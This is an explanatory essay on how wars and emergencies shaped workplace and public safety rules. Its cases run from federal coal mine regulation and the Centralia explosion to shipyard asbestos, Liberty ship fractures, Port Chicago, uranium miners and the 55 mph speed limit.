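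Deaths in coal mines rose from 1,078 in 1939 to 1,388 in 1940, a year of several large explosions. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* drew lessons from these explosions, including the ones at Bartley, West Virginia, and Neffs, Ohio. On May 7, 1941, Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines. The explosions are a likelier cause of the law than mobilization, because the country was rearming but not yet at war and the law did not rely on emergency powers.

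The law's stated purpose was to obtain information. MSHA notes that it set no safety standards, and Forbes (1954), in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, adds that inspectors had no power to make owners follow their recommendations. Inspectors could report and publicize dangers, but an owner who ignored them risked only embarrassment.

The counts below come from MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*. The rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of miners.

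| Year | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 533,267 | 1,388 | 2.60 | Several large explosions |
| 1941 | 546,692 | 1,266 | 2.32 | Inspectors gain right of entry |
| 1942 | 530,861 | 1,471 | 2.77 | |
| 1943 | 486,516 | 1,451 | 2.98 | First national seizure |
| 1944 | 453,937 | 1,298 | 2.86 | |
| 1945 | 437,921 | 1,068 | 2.44 | |
| 1946 | 463,079 | 968 | 2.09 | Second national seizure and safety code |
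| 1947 | 490,356 | 1,158 | 2.36 | Centralia; owners regain the mines |
| 1948 | 507,333 | 999 | 1.97 | |
| 1949 | 485,306 | 585 | 1.21 | |
| 1950 | 483,239 | 643 | 1.33 | |
| 1951 | 441,905 | 785 | 1.78 | West Frankfort |
| 1952 | 401,329 | 548 | 1.37 | Federal Coal Mine Safety Act |
| 1953 | 351,126 | 461 | 1.31 | |
| 1954 | 283,705 | 396 | 1.40 | |
| 1955 | 260,089 | 420 | 1.61 | |

Even though inspectors could now enter the mines, the death rate rose during the first two years of the war, partly because miners spent more time underground. Soft-coal mines ran for an average of 264 days in 1943 and 278 in 1944, more than in any year of the First World War. Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety*, analyzed the fatality rate over time and concluded that the 1941 law significantly reduced it, though the reduction would have taken a while to appear.

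### A contract that the owners did not sign

The government first seized the mines in 1943, after strikes over pay, but that seizure produced no federal safety code. In the spring of 1946 the union and the owners again failed to agree on a contract, and the miners stopped work. On May 21 President Harry Truman ordered the Interior Department to take over the mines under the War Labor Disputes Act, a wartime law still in force nine months after the fighting ended. Truman's *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession* (1946) required the department to return each mine within 60 days after it regained its earlier productive efficiency. Truman issued the order to get coal, and safety was taken up in the negotiations that followed.

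Eight days later Interior Secretary Julius Krug and Lewis signed an agreement at the White House. *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck 1947) reprints it. The agreement required the director of the Bureau of Mines to issue a "reasonable code" of safety rules within 30 days, after consulting the union and others. A federal Coal Mines Administrator would put the code into effect and could discipline or replace a mine's manager to get a violation corrected.

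The agreement also let each local union choose a safety committee to inspect its mine. If the committee believed there was immediate danger and recommended clearing an area, the manager had to clear it. The Administrator could cancel a committee's authority if he decided the committee was misusing it. The committees gave miners some of the protection that workers lose when a government bans strikes, since miners could leave a dangerous place without stopping work across the whole mine.

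Lewis got these terms partly because he was bargaining with someone who would not have to pay for them. The owners protested the next day that the agreement was unfair and ruinous, and their main complaints included the mandatory code and the committees' powers. Yet the owners still managed the mines. Mary Van Kleeck, who had proposed the night-work permits of 1918 and now directed the foundation's industrial research, wrote in the introduction to Wieck's study that the seizure "was not nationalization". She described the federal administrator as "a kind of chief personnel manager" for the industry.

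### What the code required

Two representatives from the union, two from the industry and one from the Administrator's office advised the Bureau on the code. The code took effect on July 29, 1946, after eight weeks of talks in which the owners objected to any federal code. The Bureau printed it as a small linen-covered book so that miners could carry it in their pockets and watch for violations.

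The code tightened the rules on explosives and machinery and set new standards for ventilation and dust. Mines had to keep coal dust from building up and spread rock dust, usually powdered limestone, over what remained. Fine coal dust burns explosively when a blast throws it into the air. Rock dust rises with it and absorbs heat, so the flame dies out. The ventilation rules covered the supply of fresh air and the buildup of explosive gas, and limited open flames and smoking in mines known to contain gas. Other rules prescribed how miners should charge and fire the explosives that broke up the coal.

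The code also made allowances for production. It suspended any requirement for equipment that a mine could not obtain, and the Administrator could suspend other rules to avoid "irreparable damage or great injustice". He recommended closed electric lamps everywhere but did not require them in mines where nobody had found gas.

Enforcement took several steps. An inspector who found a violation told the manager and, if the manager did not correct it promptly, reported it to the Bureau's director. The director passed it to the Administrator, who could hold hearings before acting. Even when miners were in imminent danger, the inspector had to telephone the director, who alerted the Administrator, and the Administrator then had to get the men out.

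### Centralia

On March 3, 1946, before the seizure, four officers of the union local at the Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine in Illinois wrote to Governor Dwight Green. State inspector Driscoll Scanlan had repeatedly warned about coal dust in the mine, and the state had ignored him. According to Illinois Times, the officers begged the governor to "please save our lives" by making his mining department enforce the law before the dust exploded. Green later said investigators had told him the complaint sounded much worse than the situation was.

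The dust exploded on March 25, 1947, after the mine had been under federal control for ten months and under the federal code for almost eight. Of the 142 men underground, 111 died, including three of the four men who had signed the letter. State inspectors had listed unsafe conditions a week earlier. Lewis's union said federal inspectors had also reported dangers at the mine to their superiors.

The Bureau of Mines report in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion* traces the blast to an explosive charge that was badly placed or packed with coal dust. Most of the men were waiting underground at the trains to the shaft while others lit the last charges of the shift. The flame spread through workings without rock dust and stopped at passages that had it. In the active passages, rock dust ended 500 to 1,000 feet from where men were cutting coal. The investigators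 concluded that the dust and the blasting methods violated state law and the federal code.

Other mines broke the code too. Between the start of the code and the explosion, federal inspectors made 1,723 inspections and found 46,521 violations, an average of 27 per inspection. They found only two mines that fully complied. Some violations must have been minor, and many mines needed time to buy equipment. But the government was much firmer with the union in those months. When the miners walked out in November 1946, the government went to court within days, and on March 6, 1947, the Supreme Court upheld a fine of $700,000.

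Nine days after the explosion, Krug closed 518 mines that employed 102,000 miners, about a fifth of the mines under his control. They could reopen only after a federal inspection or with the agreement of the local safety committee. He chose mines with poor ventilation, too little rock dust, dangerous blasting, or open lights and smoking near gas. He could only ask the governors of 15 states to act on 162 other dangerous mines, which the government had not seized.

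Seizure gave Krug the power to close these mines, but he did not use it until the Centralia disaster prompted him to. The closures do not seem to have reduced coal production much. Government lawyers told a court on April 24 that production had been "about normal" for ten days. The industry had more mines than it usually needed, so the mines still open could make up some of the loss.

Several state mining departments disputed the federal findings behind the closures, while Lewis wanted to shut every mine that violated the code, which would have closed nearly all of them. A spokesman for the Illinois mine owners blamed the six-day working week, which he said left too little time for safety maintenance. This explanation suited the owners, but the drive for output did make maintenance harder, because workers have to spread rock dust again as fresh coal dust settles.

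### The code without the government

The War Labor Disputes Act expired on June 30, 1947, and the owners took back their mines. Congress did not give inspectors the Administrator's powers. A law that year adopted federal safety standards for soft-coal mines and had inspectors notify the owner and the state of any violation, but MSHA notes that it had no means of enforcement and lapsed after a year.

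The code lasted longer as a contract condition than as a federal rule. The 1947 agreement between the union and the owners adopted it, according to a National History Day project on the dispute. Southern owners had opposed this as recently as September 1946, although northern owners had been ready to negotiate on that basis. Federal inspectors also kept using the code, and the Bureau issued a revised edition in 1953. The seizure therefore left the industry with a detailed national standard that the union could defend, although the government could not enforce it.

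### West Frankfort and the 1952 Act

On December 21, 1951, methane exploded in the Orient No. 2 mine at West Frankfort, Illinois, about 40 miles from Centralia, and ignited coal dust, killing 119 men. The next month Truman (1952) wrote to Congress that most such deaths could "surely have been avoided" if the Interior Department had been able to enforce federal standards. The argument was fair for West Frankfort, but he also cited Centralia, where the department had held that power for months.

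Truman signed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act on July 16, 1952. The country was fighting in Korea, but Congress passed the act under its ordinary powers, in response to an explosion. The table compares the act with the 1946 code.

| | Code of 1946 | Act of 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines covered | Soft-coal and lignite mines under federal control | Underground coal mines with at least 15 workers underground |
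| Hazards covered | Mine safety in general | Mainly explosions, fires, floods, and accidents on trains and hoists that carry miners |
| Who cleared a mine in imminent danger | The Administrator, after a telephone report | The inspector, on the spot |
| Union safety committees | Could have an area cleared | No such power |
| Duration | Until the owners regained the mines, then by contract | Permanent law |

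The Act set legal requirements, with exact figures, on many of the subjects the code covered. If the air leaving a working area contained 1.5 percent methane, miners generally had to leave and the power had to be shut off. Mines had to spread rock dust to within 40 feet of the coal face and keep enough of it there that at least 65 percent of all the dust could not burn.

If coal dust is itself one-tenth ash and moisture, each pound of it needs about 1.6 pounds of rock dust to meet that limit:

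(0.1 + 1.6) ÷ (1 + 1.6) ≈ 0.65

The required share rose by one percentage point for every 0.1 percent of methane in the air. At 0.5 percent methane it was 70 percent, and each pound of coal dust needed two pounds of rock dust. Centralia's mine would have had to extend its rock dust by hundreds of feet to meet the 40-foot rule.

When an inspector found a violation that posed no imminent danger, he set a deadline for fixing it and could clear the affected area if the owner missed it. In states with an approved inspection plan, he also needed a state inspector or a court-appointed engineer to agree. Owners of gassy mines could keep using electrical equipment that the Bureau had not approved as safe if they already owned or had ordered it.

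In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1952), Truman criticized the law's exemptions for small mines and old equipment and its complicated appeals. He also pointed out that the kinds of disaster it covered had caused only about 7 percent of coal mine deaths in the previous 20 years. James Hyslop, president of the Hanna Coal Company, explained this narrow focus by saying that individual workmen almost never cause disasters but usually play an important part in ordinary accidents (Cry Wolf Project, *Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 Quotes*). However, ordinary accidents such as roof falls also depend on how much timber and time the company gives miners.

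The Act had little visible effect on deaths overall. Coal mining killed 1.43 of every 1,000 miners a year in both the three years before 1952 and the three years after. The economist Henderson (1977), who was skeptical of safety regulation, found no significant fall in injuries in regulated mines relative to small exempt ones, or in deaths from explosions and electricity relative to other deaths. His tests could easily have missed a real benefit, because large explosions are rare and a few years without one prove little.

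Henderson also found that exempt mines rose from 63 to 82 percent of underground mines, and their share of soft-coal output from 4.6 to 8.5 percent. He attributed these increases to owners avoiding the law. But the share of soft-coal mines with 10 to 14 workers, just under the threshold, did not grow, while the share with one to four workers rose sharply. The decline of large mines as coal lost customers may explain much of the change. Congress ended the small-mine exemption in 1966, after another disaster.

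The largest fall in the death rate came earlier, from 2.77 per 1,000 miners in 1943–45 to 1.43 in 1949–51. The code and the inspections that began in 1941 may have contributed, but mines also ran for fewer days after the war. The period of federal control provides no clear evidence of a benefit. Even excluding the Centralia deaths, the rate was slightly higher in 1947 than in 1946.

Seizure probably brought a national safety code into the industry's contracts sooner than bargaining alone would have. Disasters did more than seizure to give inspectors authority, since explosions preceded both the right of entry in 1941 and the power to order miners out of a mine in 1952. The 1952 Act still left about 90 percent of fatal and injury-causing accidents to state law and the code, according to U.S. *House Report No. 91-563*.

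## When did war weaken safety or leave it on paper?

The federal code didn't save the men at Centralia because nobody enforced it, and in 1914 the British government suspended limits on munitions workers' hours. These cases cover one mine and one industry, but American injury statistics give a rough idea of how much more dangerous work became across a whole economy.

### Injuries in American factories

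The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted injuries that killed or permanently disabled workers or kept them off the job for at least a day. In manufacturing, the rate rose from 14.9 injuries per million hours worked in 1939 to 20.0 in 1943.

Between 1939 and 1943, manufacturing employment grew from about 10.3 million to 17.6 million, and the average week lengthened from about 38 hours to 45, so factory workers put in about twice as many hours in total. Injuries rose about 2.7 times. They would have only about doubled if each hour had been as dangerous as in 1939, so the extra danger per hour accounts for roughly a quarter of the injuries in 1943.

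The National Safety Council estimated that deaths at work rose only from about 17,000 in 1940 to 17,500 in 1943. Civilian employment grew from 47.5 million to 54.5 million over the same period, so deaths per worker fell by about a tenth. One reason may be that many of the new jobs were in factories, where the death rate was lower than in mines, on farms and on building sites.

Inexperience probably explains much of the increase in injuries. In late 1941 officials expected the main defense industries to employ nearly 6.9 million people, most of whom would need training, according to EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety* (2008). Officials did promote safety, and in 1942 Channing Dooley, who ran the government's program for training workers within industry, called it "fundamental in getting out maximum war production." The injury rate fell to 18.4 in 1944 but returned to 19.9 in 1946, after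 the war had ended.

These figures mostly cover accidents. They leave out diseases that appeared long after the work ended, including one caused by the insulation in warships.

### Asbestos in the shipyards

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and fire. In the 1930s the Navy began insulating turbines and pipes with amosite, a South African form that was lighter than the alternatives. Treaties at the time limited the tonnage of warships, so every pound saved on insulation allowed another pound of armor, guns or ammunition. During the war the government reserved much of the asbestos supply for defense.

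In 1930 a British government study of 363 workers established that breathing a lot of asbestos dust over many years causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. In 1938 the US Public Health Service studied 541 workers in asbestos textile factories and found only three doubtful cases of the disease where the air held fewer than 5 million dust particles per cubic foot. It suggested that figure as a tentative limit.

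The Navy's doctors knew that its workers were at risk from asbestos. In a 1941 memorandum, Charles Stephenson, the Navy doctor who pressed for the radium limit that same year, wrote of asbestos, "I am certain that we are not protecting the men as we should" (Franke and Paustenbach, 2011, *Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos*). In 1942 Philip Drinker, a Harvard engineer who was chief health consultant to the Maritime Commission, inspected the Bath Iron Works in Maine. He found a serious asbestos hazard in its pipe covering shop and asked for immediate changes.

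In early 1943, the U.S. Maritime Commission and the Navy jointly issued *Minimum Requirements for Safety and Industrial Health in Contract Shipyards*, which set rules for private yards with government contracts. The rules covered hazards from welding to solvent vapor. For jobs with asbestos dust, employers were to separate the dusty work, provide either special ventilation or respirators, and have a doctor examine workers regularly. The rules did not include the 1938 limit or any other figure for asbestos dust, so an inspector could check for ventilation or respirators but had no level at which to declare the air unsafe.

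Conditions in the yards two years later suggest that the rules had little effect where most of the work took place. *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels* (Fleischer, Viles and colleagues, 1946) covered two Navy yards and two contract yards. None of the four ventilated the ship compartments where men were fitting insulation, and very few of these men wore respirators. The air aboard ship averaged 142 million particles per cubic foot at the worst yard, and 49 million and 11 million at the two contract yards. The investigators regarded anything below 5 million as good control.

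Practical difficulties explain part of the failure. In 1944 Drinker passed on complaints from union workers and told the Navy that dust counts were "very much higher than anyone would recommend". An official replied that the yards had no satisfactory substitute for amosite and could not apply it wet because it repelled water. He suggested respirators in confined spaces. The same year, the Navy called the dust dangerous and authorized a substitute for some low-temperature pipes.

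Fleischer and colleagues, including Drinker, X-rayed 1,074 pipe coverers and found only three with asbestosis. All three had done the work for more than 20 years, which the researchers took as further reassurance. They called pipe covering "a relatively safe occupation" despite the dust.

Three cases of asbestosis among 1,074 pipe coverers should have caused concern. If the disease takes decades to show, its eventual rate can be judged only from workers with decades of exposure. Shipyards employed 132,000 people in December 1939, according to *Ships for Freedom*, and 1.7 million by late 1943, so most of the pipe coverers were new. Only 51 of the 1,074 had more than ten years in the trade, and three cases among 51 is a rate of about 6 percent. The rate among men with more than 20 years must have been at least that high. At one contract yard, two of the nine longest-serving men were ill.

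Later X-rays of 1,117 insulation workers in the New York area show how much the timing matters. Selikoff, a physician, and Hammond, an American Cancer Society epidemiologist, published the figures in 1978.

| Years since first exposure | Men X-rayed | Share with abnormal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 346 | 10% |
| 10 to 19 | 379 | 44% |
| 20 to 29 | 77 | 73% |
| 30 to 39 | 194 | 87% |
| 40 or more | 121 | 94% |

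Short exposure may not fully explain the 1946 result. At the New York rate for men with under ten years, about 100 of the newer shipyard workers would have had abnormal X-rays, but the survey reported none. However, many of those workers had probably started only a year or two earlier, and the New York figures include slight changes that the wartime doctors may not have counted as asbestosis.

The investigators also chose whom to examine in ways that could hide disease. At one Navy yard they X-rayed only 48 of 551 pipe coverers, all older men from the shop, although the air was much dustier aboard ship. Only one yard's X-rays included men who had left. The investigators argued that the 1938 textile limit did not apply because pipe coverers moved between dusty and cleaner jobs and most of the dust was not asbestos. Both conditions may have lowered the risk, but the textile limit was also for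 total dust, and nobody had measured what each man breathed over a year.

When Drinker sent the Navy the draft in 1945, he suggested giving its conclusions to officials who handled insurance, because they were worried about lawsuits from shipyard workers. In August 1945, Britain's Chief Inspector of Factories warned shipbuilders that asbestos dust might have no apparent effects at first but serious ones later, according to *The Asbestos Hazard at Shipyards*, a history by the campaign group IBAS.

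The survey also missed people who worked near the insulation. In June 1943 only about one shipyard worker in 500 was a pipe coverer, but welders, electricians and carpenters worked in the same compartments. At the Royal Navy's Devonport dockyard, doctors had found 55 cases of mesothelioma by the end of 1973. Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that rarely has any known cause other than asbestos. Only two of the 55 patients had jobs that involved handling asbestos directly.

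About 4.5 million people worked in American shipyards during the war, and nobody knows how many later died from asbestos dust. Marr (1964) found in *Asbestos Exposure During Naval Vessel Overhaul* that five workers from an insulation shop of 50 to 80 at Long Beach Naval Shipyard had retired with asbestosis. Selikoff and Hammond reported abnormal X-rays in 459 of 1,000 workers at a yard in Groton, Connecticut. These workers were volunteers, and most had started after 1950, so the figure reflects conditions in peacetime yards more than wartime ones.

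The cancers came even later. At a shipyard in Genoa, the median time from a worker's first day to death from cancer of the lung lining was about 43 years, according to *Mortality among workers exposed to asbestos at the shipyard of Genoa, Italy*. A worker hired in 1943 could therefore have died in the 1980s. From 1999 to 2015, Maine, home of the Bath yard, had the highest death rate of any state from mesothelioma, which usually starts in the lung lining, according to *Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality*. Shipyards are a likely reason, though not the only possible one.

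Franke and Paustenbach conclude that the Navy tried to protect workers with the knowledge it had. This conclusion fits the Navy's written advice better than it fits conditions aboard ship. Their paper came from a consulting firm and drew much of its evidence from documents that manufacturers had produced in asbestos lawsuits. According to Legal Newsline, they also found a widespread belief that a material so important to the war should not be subject to overly strict standards. The Labor Department adopted the limit of 5 million particles for certain government contractors in 1952, nine years after the shipyard rules.

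### Ships that cracked

The rush to build ships also created a hazard for their crews. American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, and cut the time per ship from about eight months for the early ones to an average of around six weeks by 1943. Welding helped because it was faster than riveting and novices could learn it quickly. But a welded hull was in effect one continuous piece of steel, so a crack could spread past the point where it would usually have stopped in a riveted hull, at the edge of a plate.

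On January 16, 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* lay in calm water at a dock in Portland, Oregon, when its deck and sides split and it broke almost in two. The calculated stress in the deck was less than a third of the level that normally stretches the steel permanently. That April the Secretary of the Navy appointed a board of investigation.

The board's final report in 1946 listed 4,694 welded merchant ships, 970 of which had suffered fractures. In 24 ships, a crack had crossed the entire main deck. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died. The board found that the fractures began at notches, such as the square corners of cargo hatches or flaws in the welds, and that the steel became brittle at the temperatures the ships sailed in.

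Engineers later worked out how these causes combine. In the 1950s George Irwin of the Naval Research Laboratory developed an equation for the length at which a crack in a wide plate begins to run on its own:

critical length = (2 ÷ π) × (toughness ÷ stress)²

At a deck stress of 68 megapascals, about the level calculated for the tanker *Schenectady*, a crack about 16 centimeters long would spread rapidly through brittle steel with a toughness of 34 MPa√m. In steel four times as tough, the crack would have to be about 2.5 meters long, and the crew would probably notice it first. Stress is several times higher at a square corner, so a much shorter crack could start to spread there.

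During the war, yards rounded the hatch corners and riveted straps into hulls to stop cracks from spreading, and serious fractures became less common. Changing the steel took longer. The National Bureau of Standards tested plates from broken ships with the Charpy test, in which a swinging hammer breaks a small notched bar and the loss of swing shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Plates where cracks began generally absorbed much less than plates where they stopped. Absorbing 15 foot-pounds became a common benchmark for ship steel.

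After the war the American Bureau of Shipping, the private body that set construction rules for American merchant ships, limited carbon and required more manganese in thicker plates, which made the steel tougher in the cold. The rules for ship steel began to include impact tests in the 1950s. Impact testing was about 40 years old when the first Liberty ship was launched, so mobilization led to both the failures and the pressure to use a test that already existed.

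Building quickly was probably still the right choice. German submarines sank more than 1,000 Allied merchant ships in 1942 alone, and a slower building program would have left Britain with less food and fuel. The economist Peter Thompson estimated that lower quality explained only a small part of the yards' gains in productivity. Safer hatch corners would have added little time if designers had known they needed them.

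### Port Chicago

The Navy had clearer warnings about its ammunition depot at Port Chicago, California. Most of the men who loaded ships there were Black sailors under white officers, and they had no formal training in handling ammunition. Officers set a target of ten tons per hatch per hour, posted each crew's results and bet on which would load fastest. The Coast Guard had published rules for loading explosives, and the officer in charge of its detail there warned that conditions were dangerous. When the Navy refused to change its methods, he withdrew his men.

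On the night of July 17, 1944, thousands of tons of ammunition exploded and destroyed two ships and the pier. The blast killed 320 people, 202 of them Black enlisted men, and injured about 390. Everyone close enough to see what started it died, and the Navy's court of inquiry could not determine the cause. It is therefore unknown whether the race between crews set off the explosion, but the race gave tired, untrained men a reason to handle bombs roughly.

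Three weeks later, 258 of the surviving sailors refused to go back to loading ammunition. Civilian miners could walk out of a gassy mine, but military law made it a crime for sailors to refuse dangerous work. The Navy convicted 50 of them of mutiny and sentenced them to 8 to 15 years in prison. It released most of them in early 1946 but did not exonerate them until 2024.

After the explosion, the Navy began formal training, required handlers to qualify before they loaded explosives, and redesigned some munitions to make them safer to load. It also assigned white sailors to the work. The wartime disaster brought in safety practices quickly, but the main remedy, training, had been available before it.

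### Uranium miners

No sudden explosion or public warning drew attention to the danger uranium miners faced. After the Second World War the United States needed uranium for nuclear weapons, and companies opened hundreds of mines on the Colorado Plateau, many of them on or near Navajo land. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the weapons program, was the only legal buyer of the ore.

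Uranium ore gives off radon, the same gas found in the dial painters' breath. Radon decays into solid particles that stick to dust and lodge in the lungs. German doctors had identified lung cancer among miners in Schneeberg in 1879, and by the 1930s researchers suspected radon was the cause. Ventilation was a known safeguard because fans carry the gas away before many of the particles form.

The Public Health Service began studying American uranium miners in 1950. Its engineer, Duncan Holaday, found radon levels at least as high as those in the European mines and urged ventilation. But the Service needed the companies' permission to enter, and in return it agreed not to alarm the miners. Its doctors therefore told some of the men they examined nothing about the danger. Many Navajo miners spoke little English and had few other ways to find out.

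The AEC said that the law gave it control over uranium only after the ore left the ground, and that mine safety was therefore up to the states. State protection was weak. As late as 1969, only 21 states let safety inspectors close a work area when workers were in imminent danger, according to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*. Yet in 1949 the AEC had set an exposure limit for beryllium, a toxic metal, at plants that worked for it. The AEC was the only buyer of the uranium ore, so it could probably have required mines to install ventilation and paid for the fans through a higher ore price.

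In 1955, scientists agreed on a unit for the radon hazard, the "working level." One working level is air with 100 picocuries of radon per liter and all the short-lived particles that this radon can produce. A miner who breathes such air for 170 hours, a working month, receives one working level month. In May 1967, after newspaper reports about miners with lung cancer, Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz ordered a limit of 0.3 working levels, or about 3.6 working level months a year. The industry and other agencies objected, and within months the government settled on 12 working level months a year. It cut the limit to 4 in 1971.

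A year in air at 10 working levels, which was not unusual in the early mines, exposed a miner to 120 working level months, ten times even the looser limit of 1967. Researchers who followed more than 4,000 of the miners for decades found that white miners died of lung cancer about four times as often as expected, and American Indian miners more than three times as often. Smoking explains some of the excess among white miners, but few Navajo miners smoked heavily.

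Wirtz based his order on the Walsh-Healey Act of 1936, so the Labor Department had the legal power to act throughout the 17 years after the health study began. European doctors had published the evidence and American officials discussed it with the states, so secrecy alone cannot explain the delay. The priority officials gave to uranium production mattered at least as much. Congress apologized to the miners in 1990 and offered $100,000 to each one who qualified.

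### Planning for the next mobilization

In the 1980s the Industrial College of the Armed Forces, where officers studied how to supply a war, considered whether the government should relax federal safety and environmental rules in a future mobilization. In *Safety and Environmental Regulation in Industrial Mobilization*, Durrwachter, Kane and Thompson (1985) started from the hypothesis that these rules had raised the cost of weapons and would slow any rush to produce more. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed officials, trade associations and defense contractors.

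They found little support for it. They put the cost of the rules at about 1 to 2 percent of capital spending, plus a smaller amount for operations, and concluded that compliance should not delay production. Large contractors had already paid for most of the necessary changes. General Dynamics, which made tanks, fighters and submarines, said it would meet the rules during a surge because injuries and illness rose with output and skilled workers were hard to replace. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas pointed out that new workers had especially high accident rates in their first 90 days.

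The law already allowed the Labor Secretary to grant exemptions from job safety rules to avoid serious harm to national defense. Four of the six environmental statutes that covered private contractors, however, had no waiver for a national emergency. Durrwachter and colleagues doubted that companies would want waivers, because a waiver would not protect them from a lawsuit 30 years later. Shipyard workers with asbestosis were still suing over exposure from the Second World War.

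They proposed that the government plan waivers in advance with the states, rather than order a general suspension, and study who would be liable for harm that appeared after a mobilization. They also wanted the Defense Production Act's system for allocating scarce materials to cover pollution controls and safety equipment, so that a factory would not have to choose between meeting its deadline and waiting for a fan.

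Their evidence came mostly from large, established contractors. They acknowledged that smaller suppliers probably paid more to comply and that much of the government's stored machinery did not meet current safety standards. In one chapter they wrote that many plants might be unable to comply during a surge without delaying production, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. General Dynamics had spent $400,000 replacing one unsafe press after failing to get parts to modify it, and the government's stockpile had no compliant replacement.

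## Do emergency rules outlast the emergency?

The American government let the Working Conditions Service expire soon after the First World War, but it kept certifying batches of penicillin for 37 years after the Second. Research on the growth of government finds that states keep part of what they gain in a crisis, which suggests that penicillin's case should be the normal one.

### Ratchets in spending and power

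Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, described what economists now call the displacement effect. British government spending per person, adjusted for inflation, peaked in each world war, then fell to a plateau higher than the prewar one. In another chapter of the same book, *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories*, they concluded that neither long-running influences on spending nor the continuing costs of past wars could fully explain the rise.

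Peacock and Wiseman argued that in quiet times, voters' ideas about a tolerable level of tax hold government spending down. A war persuades people to pay more, and afterward they are used to it, so the government can afford things it could not afford before. Wars also make governments notice social problems they had overlooked, which Peacock and Wiseman called the inspection effect. This effect comes closest to the history of safety rules, since the need for shells led British investigators to go into factories and count the output of tired workers.

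According to the economics website Econlib, Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis it raised taxes, started programs and took on regulatory powers, and afterward it gave up much of this but never all of it. For example, a government that spent 10 percent of national income before a war, 50 percent at its height and 20 percent afterward would have given up three-quarters of the increase but would still be spending twice its prewar share of national income.

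Higgs thought crises also changed people's beliefs about what government should do, which made each expansion harder to reverse. Critics reply that he neglects other explanations for a larger state. The Independent Institute, a think tank, describes an extension of his model to overlapping crises. In its example, the United States built nuclear weapons out of fear of Nazi Germany and expanded the program out of fear of the Soviet Union.

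Later tests give the spending theory partial support. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, examined British data back to 1836 and found four abrupt shifts in the ratio of government spending to national output, but only two coincided with major upheavals. For the United States, *Measuring the Effect of Structural Change on Long-Term Public Expenditure Growth* found a significant break between 1929–45 and 1946–81. That break could reflect the Cold War as easily as habits formed during the world war. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, in *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, found ratchets around the Second World War in spending on veterans and in transfers such as pensions, both of which go to people who know what they would lose if the payments stopped.

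Safety rules are easier to lose than spending. A worker whom a machine guard saves from injury usually never finds out, so few people will write to Congress to defend the rule, while the employer who pays for the guard knows its price. Spending totals can also hide the loss of particular programs. Federal spending stayed well above its prewar level in the 1920s although the Working Conditions Service was gone. Higgs himself warned against relying on budgets. In a passage that the blog Liberty and Responsibility (2013) quotes, he says changes in the government's scope and power don't leave the "easily retrieved record" that economists like to work with.

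Safety measures with a single upfront cost may outlast the rule that required them. A factory that has already installed a fan, for example, gains little by removing it. Measures that impose a daily burden, such as shorter shifts, lack that advantage. The best-documented peacetime emergency rule was of this second kind, because it made drivers' trips longer.

### The 55 mph speed limit

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States because of its support for Israel in that month's war. Congress responded with the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act, which set a national maximum speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. Most states had allowed 70 or 75. States that kept a higher limit risked losing federal highway money, and by March 1974 every state had complied.

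Road deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, a drop of 16 percent, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2014*, published by the federal road safety agency. Some of that came from driving less. Americans drove about 2.5 percent fewer miles in 1974, and at the 1973 death rate this would have prevented about 1,340 deaths:

54,052 × 0.0248 ≈ 1,340

That is 15 percent of the drop in deaths. Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), a study that Congress had requested, counted roughly 9,100 fewer deaths. It attributed only about 800 of them, or 9 percent, to reduced travel, because it used a smaller estimate of the fall in travel. It attributed another 1,700 or so to cars and roads that were getting safer every year anyway, and its committee concluded that slower and more uniform speeds accounted for 3,000 to 5,000.

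The pattern across roads supports the committee's conclusion. The death rate per mile fell 32 percent on interstate highways, where speeds changed most, and did not change on local streets. The share of Friday and Saturday deaths that occurred late in the evening rose, which is evidence against the explanation that people gave up their most dangerous trips first. However, a highway speed limit can't fully explain the 17 percent fall in pedestrian deaths.

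The federal government had imposed a national speed limit once before, 35 miles per hour during the Second World War, to save fuel and rubber. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025) shows that road deaths fell 40 percent between 1941 and 1943. But miles driven fell 38 percent, so deaths per mile fell only slightly, and rationing probably saved more lives than the limit. In 1974, travel hardly fell and deaths per mile dropped about 14 percent.

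The wartime speed limit ended with the war. The oil embargo was over by the spring of 1974, but in January 1975 President Ford signed a law that made the 55 mph limit permanent. By then its supporters were defending it mainly as a way to save lives. The committee illustrated how a lower speed does this with an example of three drivers who see a truck lying across the road 290 feet ahead. The driver going 65 mph hits it at 35 mph, the one going 60 hits it at 22, and the one going 55 stops in time.

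After ten years, the committee estimated that the 55 mph limit still prevented 2,000 to 4,000 deaths a year and added about a billion hours to motorists' time on the road, or seven hours each. Three-quarters of the public supported the limit in polls, but in 1983 more than half of drivers on 55 mph roads exceeded it in 37 states. The law was supposed to take highway money from those states, but allowances for inaccurate speedometers and sampling errors kept most of them in technical compliance. Police could not fully enforce the limit either, with one state patrol officer on duty for every 190 miles of road it covered.

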